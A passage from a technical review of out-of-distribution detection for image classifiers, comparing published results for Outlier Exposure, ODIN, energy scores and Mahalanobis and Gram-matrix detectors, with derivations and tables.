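If ODIN's gradient norms follow this pattern, its perturbation step will favour familiar images even more after outlier exposure. However, the maps show only a few example images, and they don't measure the norm that ODIN uses because guided gradients discard negative signals. The house-number classifier also detected outliers almost perfectly without perturbation, so there was little left to improve.

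### Using every class probability as the score

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* compares two scores, the MSP and H(U;p), on the same fine-tuned networks. H(U;p) is the cross-entropy that OE minimises on auxiliary outliers, so a high value indicates a familiar input.

The earlier identity linking this quantity to U1 holds because each class's log probability equals that of the predicted class minus the gap between their logits:

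log p_i(x) = log MSP(x) − Δ_i

Averaging over all N classes and reversing the sign gives

H(U; p(x)) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(x) = ((N−1)/N) · U1(x) − log MSP(x)

For the ten-class example, H(U;p) is 5.11 for the sofa picture and 2.94 for the parked airplane, so it ranks them as U1 does.

The next table gives the paper's results in percent, averaged over eight OOD datasets and ten runs. FPR95 follows OE's convention.

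| Trained on | Classes | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, H(U;p) | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, H(U;p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.50 | 9.04 | 97.81 | 97.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 38.50 | 33.31 | 87.89 | 88.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 13.99 | 7.45 | 92.18 | 95.45 |
| Places365 | 365 | 28.21 | 19.58 | 90.57 | 92.53 |

H(U;p) was better on all four networks. It removed about 5% of the false alarms on CIFAR-10, 13% on CIFAR-100, 47% on Tiny ImageNet and 31% on Places365. The larger gains on networks with more classes fit the theory above.

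Most of the average gain on Tiny ImageNet came from two datasets of random noise. After OE, the MSP still had FPR95 values of 45.4% and 49.0% on these, compared with at most 11.6% on the other six datasets. Those six had so few errors left that the noise sets must account for at least two-thirds of the average reduction in FPR95. On one of the noise sets, AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the average AUROC gain.

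The Places365 results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning with outliers helps in ordinary use. Few errors were left to remove on the three artificial datasets, so at least two-thirds of the reduction must have come from real images. On CIFAR-100, the errors on artificial images were almost exactly as large as the total reduction, so we can't tell from the averages whether real photographs benefited.

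These results support high-temperature scoring only indirectly. The U1 term in H(U;p) has no upper limit, while the −log MSP term lies between 0 and log N, or 4.6 for a hundred classes, so U1 often has the larger influence on the ranking. But when two inputs have equal U1, H(U;p) is higher for the one with the less certain label, while a softmax score in the high-temperature limit ranks them equally.

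OE also trained the network to lower H(U;p) on outliers, which gives this score an advantage that ODIN lacks. The comparison doesn't include ODIN's perturbation, or H(U;p) on the networks before OE, so it can't show whether the new score gained more or less after fine-tuning. It does show that an OE network's output contains useful information that the MSP ignores. Computing U1 on the same networks would test the high-temperature limit directly, without extra training.

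### Energy scores after outlier exposure

Subtracting an input's average logit from its energy score at T = 1 gives H(U;p):

H(U; p(x)) = E(x; 1) − (1/N) Σ_i f_i(x)

The energy score therefore ranks inputs in the same order as H(U;p) unless their average logits differ. In principle, this exception could be serious, because the earlier outlier with four logits of 6 has a flat prediction but a higher energy score than the dog photograph.

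Common training methods make such an outlier unlikely. For both the classification loss and the OE loss, the gradients with respect to an input's logits sum to zero, so if the final layer is linear, neither loss can change the sum of its class weight vectors, which determines the average logit. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay steadily shrinks this sum. After long training, the average logit should be close to zero for every input, and energy should rank inputs almost as H(U;p) does. This argument doesn't hold for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately.

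The CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet networks in the OE experiments were trained with momentum and weight decay, so on those networks the energy score probably beats the MSP by about as much as H(U;p) does. This is an inference from the training method, and an engineer can check it by measuring how much the average logit varies between inputs.

The main comparison in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* changes the score along with the training loss, so it doesn't directly show whether the gains add up. The table gives FPR95 for a Wide ResNet, in percent and by ODIN's convention, averaged over six OOD datasets.

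| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 51.04 | 80.41 |
| Ordinary | ODIN | 35.71 | 74.64 |
| Ordinary | Energy | 33.01 | 73.60 |
| OE | MSP | 8.53 | 58.10 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Energy | 3.32 | 47.55 |

Energy fine-tuning beats OE by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 points on CIFAR-100, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the loss and how much from the score. Separating the two would require testing the energy score on the OE network and MSP on the energy-tuned one.

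Changing only the score to H(U;p) after OE lowered FPR95 by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the new loss produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10, while the score may have contributed substantially on CIFAR-100. The two experiments used different test sets and definitions of FPR95, so these figures only roughly separate the two effects.

The energy paper also tested its detector at temperatures from 1 to 1000 and found that higher temperatures made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish. At a high temperature, energy ranks inputs by their average logit, which SGD with weight decay leaves nearly constant across inputs. A team that switches to energy after OE should therefore keep T at 1.

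### ODIN on networks trained with outliers

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on detectors, but their results on unaltered images cover all four cells of the stacking test. They trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with λ = 0.5 as in the original OE recipe. ODIN used T = 1000 throughout, with an ε of 0.0004 for traffic signs, 0.0014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0028 for CIFAR-100.

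The following results are FPR95 in percent by ODIN's convention, with AUROC in brackets, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Trained on | Plain, MSP | Plain, ODIN | OE, MSP | OE, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 1.13 (98.45) | 1.42 (98.81) | 0.02 (99.92) | 0.02 (99.92) |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.67 (91.61) | 25.76 (93.92) | 4.47 (98.54) | 4.17 (98.55) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.72 (71.89) | 58.84 (83.63) | 56.49 (87.73) | 47.59 (90.14) |

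Adding ODIN to OE helped most on CIFAR-100, where it lowered FPR95 by 8.9 points and raised AUROC. On CIFAR-10, it lowered FPR95 by only 0.3 points, and on traffic signs, OE alone left almost no room for improvement.

The gains overlap considerably. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, ODIN halved the number of OOD images mistaken for in-distribution ones, but after OE it reduced that number by only 7%. On CIFAR-100, the reduction shrank from 28% to 16%. ODIN kept more of its benefit on CIFAR-100, where OE left more errors, as the theory for temperature would suggest.

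Several features of the experiment limit what it can establish about ODIN after ordinary fine-tuning:

- **Training.** The paper describes a single training schedule of 100 epochs for the CIFAR networks, starting from a learning rate of 0.1. The OE networks therefore apparently saw outliers from the beginning, whereas the usual recipe adds them for ten epochs at the end.
- **Settings.** Chen and colleagues changed temperature and perturbation together, so either could be responsible for the gain. They chose the settings on random noise and report one ε per dataset for all networks. Retuning on the OE network might have produced a larger improvement.
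- **Repetition.** Each experiment ran once. Both scores use the same OE network, so differences between separately trained networks don't affect the 8.9-point gain. But another OE network might show a different gain, and 0.3 points is too little to rely on.
- **Test images.** For the CIFAR networks, the OOD images show house numbers, textures and scenes. They include the shrunken LSUN photographs that OpenOOD excludes because of their artefacts. None of these sets tests near-OOD detection.

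The experiment is direct evidence that ODIN can help a network trained with outliers, but it does not isolate the effect of either ODIN component after fine-tuning. A better test would start from the original OE recipe and compare the MSP, temperature scaling alone (T = 1000) and full ODIN across several networks.

The same paper tests ODIN on networks trained with ALOE, its own variant of OE, which makes small adversarial changes to both the labelled images and the outliers during training. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 5.47% to 4.48% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.99% to 58.48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is less than half the gain after ordinary OE, so the way a network is trained with outliers affects how much ODIN helps.

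Chen and colleagues also altered the test images to fool the detectors, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. On CIFAR-10, this raised OE's FPR95 to 99.99%, and adding ODIN lowered it only to 99.02%. On traffic signs, ODIN lowered it from 25.85% to 14.14%. The attack targeted the ordinary softmax output, without ODIN's temperature or perturbation, so an attacker who knew about ODIN could probably push the FPR95 with ODIN higher on both datasets.

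### An earlier test with narrower outliers

The forerunner of OE that Lee and colleagues tested is called the confidence loss. It adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the network's prediction on outliers:

KL(U ‖ p(x′)) = H(U; p(x′)) − log N

Since log N is constant, this term has the same gradient as OE's outlier loss. The main difference is that Lee and colleagues took their outliers from either a single dataset or a generative network, while OE used a large and varied collection.

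One experiment used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN house numbers as the only outliers. The next table gives FPR95 in percent by ODIN's convention, with AUROC in brackets.

| OOD images | Plain, MSP | Plain, ODIN | Confidence loss, MSP | Confidence loss, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, also used in training | 87.2 (71.0) | 62.9 (86.7) | 0.4 (99.9) | 0.4 (99.6) |
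| TinyImageNet | 89.7 (59.2) | 88.6 (69.1) | 89.9 (52.1) | 91.6 (65.6) |
| LSUN | 89.3 (56.3) | 86.7 (71.9) | 91.9 (51.5) | 92.9 (67.1) |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 (49.6) | 96.2 (70.9) | 99.0 (13.5) | 100.0 (57.2) |

The network learned to recognise house numbers but became slightly worse at detecting everything else. This left many errors for ODIN to correct on the three unseen datasets, yet FPR95 rose slightly on each. Imperfect generalisation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for temperature to help.

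The AUROC results are more favourable, with gains of more than 13 points on all three unseen sets. AUROC and FPR95 can disagree because Lee and colleagues chose ODIN's settings to minimise detection error, so the chosen setting can have a worse FPR95 than the plain MSP. There is also reason for some caution about the AUROC figures, because the paper's results contain at least one numerical error. It lists a best detection accuracy of 40.4% for ODIN on Gaussian noise after training with the confidence loss, although accepting every image would give 50%.

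Results on a 13-layer VGGNet, another convolutional network, favour ODIN slightly more. After the same training on SVHN outliers, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 90.1% to 87.8% on TinyImageNet and from 89.5% to 86.3% on LSUN. Both detectors still accepted most of the out-of-distribution images as in-distribution.

With the datasets reversed, AlexNet was trained on house numbers with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Its FPR95 with the MSP was at most 0.1% on all four OOD datasets, three of them unseen in training. ODIN had lowered FPR95 on the plain network from between 41% and 58% to between 17% and 45%, but after training with the confidence loss there were almost no errors left to remove. House numbers probably look so different from photographs that the network can learn the difference from one varied set of photographs.

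Lee and colleagues also trained a generator together with the classifier to produce outliers near the edge of the training data. The MSP on the jointly trained network typically beat ODIN on an ordinary network, and applying ODIN to the jointly trained network improved detection further. They conclude that their training method can improve all earlier detectors. This doesn't hold for the confidence loss with every choice of outliers. In the table, training with SVHN as the outliers made ODIN's FPR95 worse on all three unseen datasets.

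Their absolute results are probably optimistic. They tuned the loss weight, batch size and learning rate with 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, and they report the best test result for each method.

### Temperature for calibration after OE

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* also combines temperature with OE in a calibration experiment. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a classifier with some labelled examples held out, and fine-tune a copy of it with OE.
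2. Fit a calibration temperature for each of the two networks on the held-out examples.
3. Test both on equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, counting every prediction on an OOD input as wrong.

Calibration error is measured here as the root mean square difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of about 100 predictions. With temperature tuning on the networks both with and without OE, OE lowered this error from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10, from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.0% to 6.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

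Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on familiar images and assigns 95% confidence to every input, familiar or not. It is perfectly calibrated on the familiar images, so temperature tuning has nothing to correct. When half of the inputs are OOD, its accuracy falls to 47.5% while its confidence stays at 95%. OE matters here because it can lower the confidence on only the OOD inputs.

This experiment compares temperature alone with temperature plus OE, so it measures what OE adds to temperature. To test whether temperature helps detection after OE, it would also need results from the OE network without temperature tuning. It also uses calibration temperatures, which are usually far below ODIN's 1000.

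Another correction in the paper improves calibration without affecting detection at all. It rescales each confidence p to

(p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

A prediction that gives all N classes equal probability still has a confidence of 1/N, or 10% for ten classes, even though any prediction on an OOD input is wrong. The rescaling lowers that confidence to zero. It cut the OE network's calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 9.3% to 6.7%, but it can't change AUROC or FPR95 because it keeps inputs in the same order of confidence.

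Lee and colleagues report calibration error with and without temperature scaling, for networks trained with and without their generated outliers, testing only on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 18.45% to 7.07% on the plain network and from 14.62% to 6.19% on the one trained with outliers. On house numbers, the corresponding drops were from 5.30% to 2.80% and from 5.13% to 1.39%. Temperature scaling therefore still improves calibration after this kind of training, whether or not a high temperature improves detection.

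### Where both methods fail

OE and ODIN are both weak on near-OOD data. Neither improved detection much in the earlier tests with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and OE lowered AUPR from 34.3% to 32.6%.

Held-out classes were similarly hard to detect. When Liang and colleagues left 20 CIFAR-100 classes out of training, ODIN lowered FPR95 by at most 4 points on any of three architectures. OE likewise did not improve a scene classifier's FPR95 on unfamiliar kinds of scene.

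The formula for the ideal OE prediction suggests a common cause. Suppose a CIFAR-100 network is given an image of an ordinary car whose features closely match those of a pickup truck, one of its classes. Those features fall in a region full of labelled images, where w is small, so the network predicts a pickup truck with high confidence. A real pickup truck gets nearly the same logits, so temperature, H(U;p) and energy can barely separate the two. Perturbation could separate them only if the network's gradients at the two images differed.

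Adding cars to the auxiliary set would raise w in that region, but as long as the network can't tell cars from pickup trucks, it would also become less confident on pickup trucks. The extra outliers help only if fine-tuning teaches the network features that distinguish the two.

These results come from separate networks, and none of the experiments scored an OE network with ODIN on near-OOD images, so they don't prove that combining the methods would fail there. Difficulty also depends on which dataset the network was trained on. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, each method clearly lowered FPR95 on its own, so that pair could be a starting point for testing whether ODIN adds anything to OE on near-OOD data.

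## Feature-based detectors on networks fine-tuned with outliers

Feature-based detectors try to use information that a network's last layer discards. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, that layer reduces 512 features to ten logits, so images with identical logits can have very different features. For example, the network may give an ordinary car and a pickup truck almost the same logits but represent them differently in its hidden layers. Papadopoulos and colleagues combined two feature-based detectors, the Mahalanobis detector and the Gram-matrix detector, with training on outliers.

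### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. Let z(x) be the features just before the final layer. The detector computes their mean μ_c for each class c in the training set, and a single covariance matrix Σ for the spread of features around their own class means. The score is

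M(x) = max_c −(z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is zero at a class mean and becomes more negative farther away. The inverse covariance adjusts each distance for how much the features usually vary in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. An image two units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4, or 1. Two units along the second feature give 4/0.25, or 16.

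Expanding the squared distance shows what this adds to the softmax:

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when a classifier compares classes. The other terms are linear in z, as logits are. The Mahalanobis score keeps the first term, so it can reject an image of a parked airplane whose features lie far from every class mean, even when the softmax strongly favours "truck".

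Lee and colleagues add two refinements. First, they perturb the input slightly, as ODIN does, but to raise M(x) instead of the softmax score. Second, they compute a score M_ℓ(x) at each layer ℓ and combine the scores as Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). They fit the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression on validation images, and the weights can be close to zero for layers that don't help.

These refinements provide much of the performance. The following results give the true negative rate (TNR) for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD data. TNR is the share of OOD images rejected when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and equals 100% minus FPR95 as ODIN defines it.

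| Detector | TNR, % |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5 |
| ODIN | 86.6 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 54.5 |
| With perturbation | 92.3 |
| With several layers | 91.5 |
| With both | 96.4 |

Without either refinement, the Mahalanobis detector performs much worse than ODIN, so its performance depends heavily on the data used to choose the step size and layer weights.

### The Gram-matrix detector

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, check whether the activity inside the network is typical of the class it predicts. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. The detector records which channels respond together:

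1. For each layer, arrange the activations in a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix FFᵀ then has an entry for each pair of channels, the sum over positions of the product of their activations.
2. Repeat this with every activation raised to the power p, for p from 1 to 10, and take the p-th root of each resulting entry. Higher powers emphasise the strongest activations.
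3. For each class, record the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
4. For a new image, find the predicted class and measure how far each entry falls outside that class's range, as a fraction of the limit it crosses.
5. Add up the deviations in each layer, divide by that layer's average deviation on held-out in-distribution images, and sum over the layers.

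Suppose one entry ranges from 10 to 50 for trucks. If the network classifies an airplane as a truck and that entry is 60, the entry adds (60 − 50)/50, or 0.2, to the layer's deviation. A value of 5 would add 0.5, and a value of 30 would add nothing. A high total marks the image as OOD.

The detector needs no OOD images, input perturbation or fitted layer weights. To save time and storage, Sastry and Oore use the row sums of the Gram matrix instead of every entry, which changed their results by less than 0.5%.

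### How a loss on the output changes the features

OE's loss depends only on the class probabilities, but its gradient passes back through the whole network. If the final layer computes each logit as f_i = w_iᵀz + b_i, the gradient of the outlier loss with respect to the features is

Σ_i (p_i − 1/N) · w_i

For the parked airplane in the four-class example, this is about 0.74 · w_truck − 0.25 · w_cat − 0.25 · w_dog − 0.24 · w_horse. Lowering the loss moves the airplane's features away from the truck weights and towards the others, while the classification loss keeps the features of real trucks on the truck side. Together, the two losses push the hidden layers to separate airplanes from trucks, which would also increase the airplane's distance from the truck mean.

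They don't guarantee it, though. Fine-tuning could lower the loss by changing only the final layer, which would leave every feature and Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Even if the features change, ten equal logits impose only nine linear conditions on the 512 features of a ResNet-34, so outliers with flat predictions can still lie in many places in feature space. Fine-tuning can also spread out the features of familiar images, which enlarges Σ and shrinks the distances.

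Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that training on outliers gives a post-training detector better features. They support this with detection results, but the argument holds only if the results isolate the effect of the features.

### Combining the detectors with OECC

Their experiments use OECC, the variant of OE that also controls confidence on familiar images. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. The learning rate started at 0.001, and each batch contained 128 labelled images and 256 outliers. They then applied the feature-based detector to the fine-tuned network.

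| | Mahalanobis experiment | Gram experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning epochs, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 30 / 20 / 5 | 30 / 10 / 5 |
| Data for tuning the OECC loss weights | 1,000 images from each pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets | Artificial outliers, such as noise and jigsaws |
| Data for tuning the detector | The same 1,000 images | Held-out in-distribution images |

The Mahalanobis experiment used samples of the test OOD data to set up the detector and to choose the training loss. Lee and colleagues say their detector can keep its performance when tuned on in-distribution images alone, but this experiment didn't test that version. The Gram experiment needed no OOD samples from the test data.

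The next table gives the TNR in percent, without and with OECC, from the 2019 preprint by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

| Trained on | OOD images | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 → 97.3 | 97.6 → 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 → 98.8 | 98.7 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 → 99.7 | 99.6 → 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 → 93.0 | 81.4 → 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 → 92.3 | 95.1 → 95.8 |
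| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 → 95.6 | 97.0 → 98.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 → 99.9 | 85.7 → 98.3 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.9 → 100.0 | 99.3 → 100.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 99.9 → 100.0 | 99.4 → 100.0 |

OECC improved the TNR in all 18 comparisons. For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution fell from 9.1% to 4.4%. The Gram detector improved most on the SVHN network against CIFAR-10, where that share fell from 14.3% to 1.7%. This test favoured OECC because the CIFAR images come from the same collection as the training outliers.

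The Mahalanobis comparison may not start from the same network. In the later version of the OECC paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues say they compared their combined results with those Lee and colleagues had published, so some of the smaller gains could reflect differences between training runs. The experiments also lack a control network fine-tuned for the same number of extra epochs without outliers.

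The later version also repeats the Gram experiment with slightly different baselines. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the TNR without OECC is 80.8% instead of 81.4%, while the combined result stays at 87.2%. This 0.6-point difference is small compared with the large gains, but it makes a gain of half a point weak evidence.

### Where the combination did worse

AUROC did not always improve when the TNR did. For the Gram detector on CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, adding OECC raised the TNR but lowered AUROC from 99.0% to 98.8%.

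The clearest loss was on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the Gram detector's TNR fell from 89.4% to 88.9% and its AUROC from 97.4% to 97.0%. In the later version, TNR fell slightly more, from 89.3% to 88.3%. Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned this network with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the rate they used for the other DenseNets, which may have disturbed its features more. On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, however, OECC raised the Gram detector's TNR against CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 98.5%.

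The later version adds AUPR with OOD as the positive class. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, OECC lowered this AUPR for all three OOD sets. On LSUN it fell from 99.4% to 98.8%, even though the TNR rose. This may be because fine-tuning gave a few familiar images very large deviations. Such images would hardly affect the TNR, because its threshold already allows the detector to reject 5% of familiar images, but they would reduce precision among the inputs the detector flags most strongly.

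### The missing comparison

These experiments show that training on outliers usually helps a feature-based detector. The tables omit the MSP's results on the same OECC network, so they don't show whether the detector's gains add to OECC's.

The later version doesn't fill this gap for the ResNet-34 or the DenseNet. It reports results for OECC with the MSP only on Wide ResNets, and those results use OE's definition of FPR95. The next table therefore gives a rough comparison by AUROC, in percent.

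| Trained on | OOD images | OECC with MSP, Wide ResNet | OECC with Mahalanobis, ResNet-34 | OECC with Gram, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |

The Gram detector's most impressive gain was on the SVHN network, but this is the weakest evidence for stacking because OECC with the MSP already separated the two datasets almost perfectly. That OECC result, however, came from a network with a different design and far more training images. The CIFAR-100 results are more promising because the MSP still made many more errors there after OECC.

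Even there, the comparison isn't conclusive, because the Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of being tuned on OOD images and the LSUN results may depend on how the images were prepared. The Gram result on CIFAR-100 against SVHN avoids both problems and suggests a gain of about 2 points, but it still compares different networks. A direct test would take little compute, since one pass through the fine-tuned ResNet-34 produces both the softmax output and the features.

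### The effect of the test images and tuning data

The ResNet-34 tests use TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. OpenOOD excludes these shrunken images because of their artefacts. Guglielmo and Masana list results for the Gram detector on OpenOOD's image sets. The table compares the detector's AUROC, in percent, on ordinary networks.

| Trained on | OOD images | ResNet-34, Papadopoulos and colleagues | ResNet-18, OpenOOD |
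|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.4 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.6 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 99.0 | 53.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the two sources report nearly the same result for house numbers but differ by 45 points on TinyImageNet. The different networks alone are unlikely to explain this. Gram matrices capture textures and other aspects of visual style, so the detector may be responding to the effects of resizing instead of the unfamiliar objects. If so, the TinyImageNet and LSUN gains from OECC are weak evidence of how the combination would handle normally prepared photographs.

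For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers had an AUROC of 98.4% in the tables by Papadopoulos and colleagues, but 53.8% in the OpenOOD results. The tuning data may explain the gap, since the higher figure came from tuning on a sample of the SVHN images, while OpenOOD uses one validation set for all its tests. Artefacts from shrinking can't explain it, because the SVHN images are already 32×32 pixels.

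The Gram detector is also weak on near-OOD images. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was only 58.3% in the OpenOOD results, while OECC with the MSP reached 94.9% on a Wide ResNet. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the Gram detector does worse than OE and OECC on this pair, but they left the pair out of their combination experiments. Replacing the MSP with the Gram detector after fine-tuning could therefore lose much of the benefit of training on outliers.

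### Nearest-neighbour, clipping and scaling detectors

Some newer detectors do better than these two on OpenOOD. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th closest training image, so it doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cluster. The relative Mahalanobis detector compares the distance to each class with the distance to the training data as a whole. Guglielmo and Masana list these average AUROC values, in percent, for networks with ordinary training.

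| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 87.9 | 66.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| ReAct (clipping) | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| SCALE (scaling) | 85.2 | 90.4 |

These results don't show which detector would work best after OE, because fine-tuning changes the activations that all of them use. The nearest-neighbour detector would benefit if fine-tuning moved outliers away from the training features, but it would need a new store of features from the fine-tuned network.

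ReAct, which relies on outliers producing unusually large activations, may have less effect after OE. A cap of 3 reduces activations of (9, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0), but changes nothing if fine-tuning has already reduced them to (2, 1, 0). An engineer also has to recompute the cap after fine-tuning, because ReAct sets it from the activations of training images.

The theory behind SCALE requires the ratio of mean activation to standard deviation to be higher for familiar images than for outliers. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition failed in three of OpenOOD's four main setups. When it fails, removing small activations can separate the two groups better than scaling all activations. Training with outliers could change the ratio for either group, so it could make SCALE more or less suitable for the same architecture.

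Normalising feature vectors to a common length may also have a different effect after OE. On ordinary networks, it lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 from 69.5% to 46.2% on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 49.5% to 52.0% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Fine-tuning on outliers could shorten the outliers' feature vectors, because features close to zero give nearly equal logits when the class biases are similar. Normalising would then remove a difference in length that the detector could have used.
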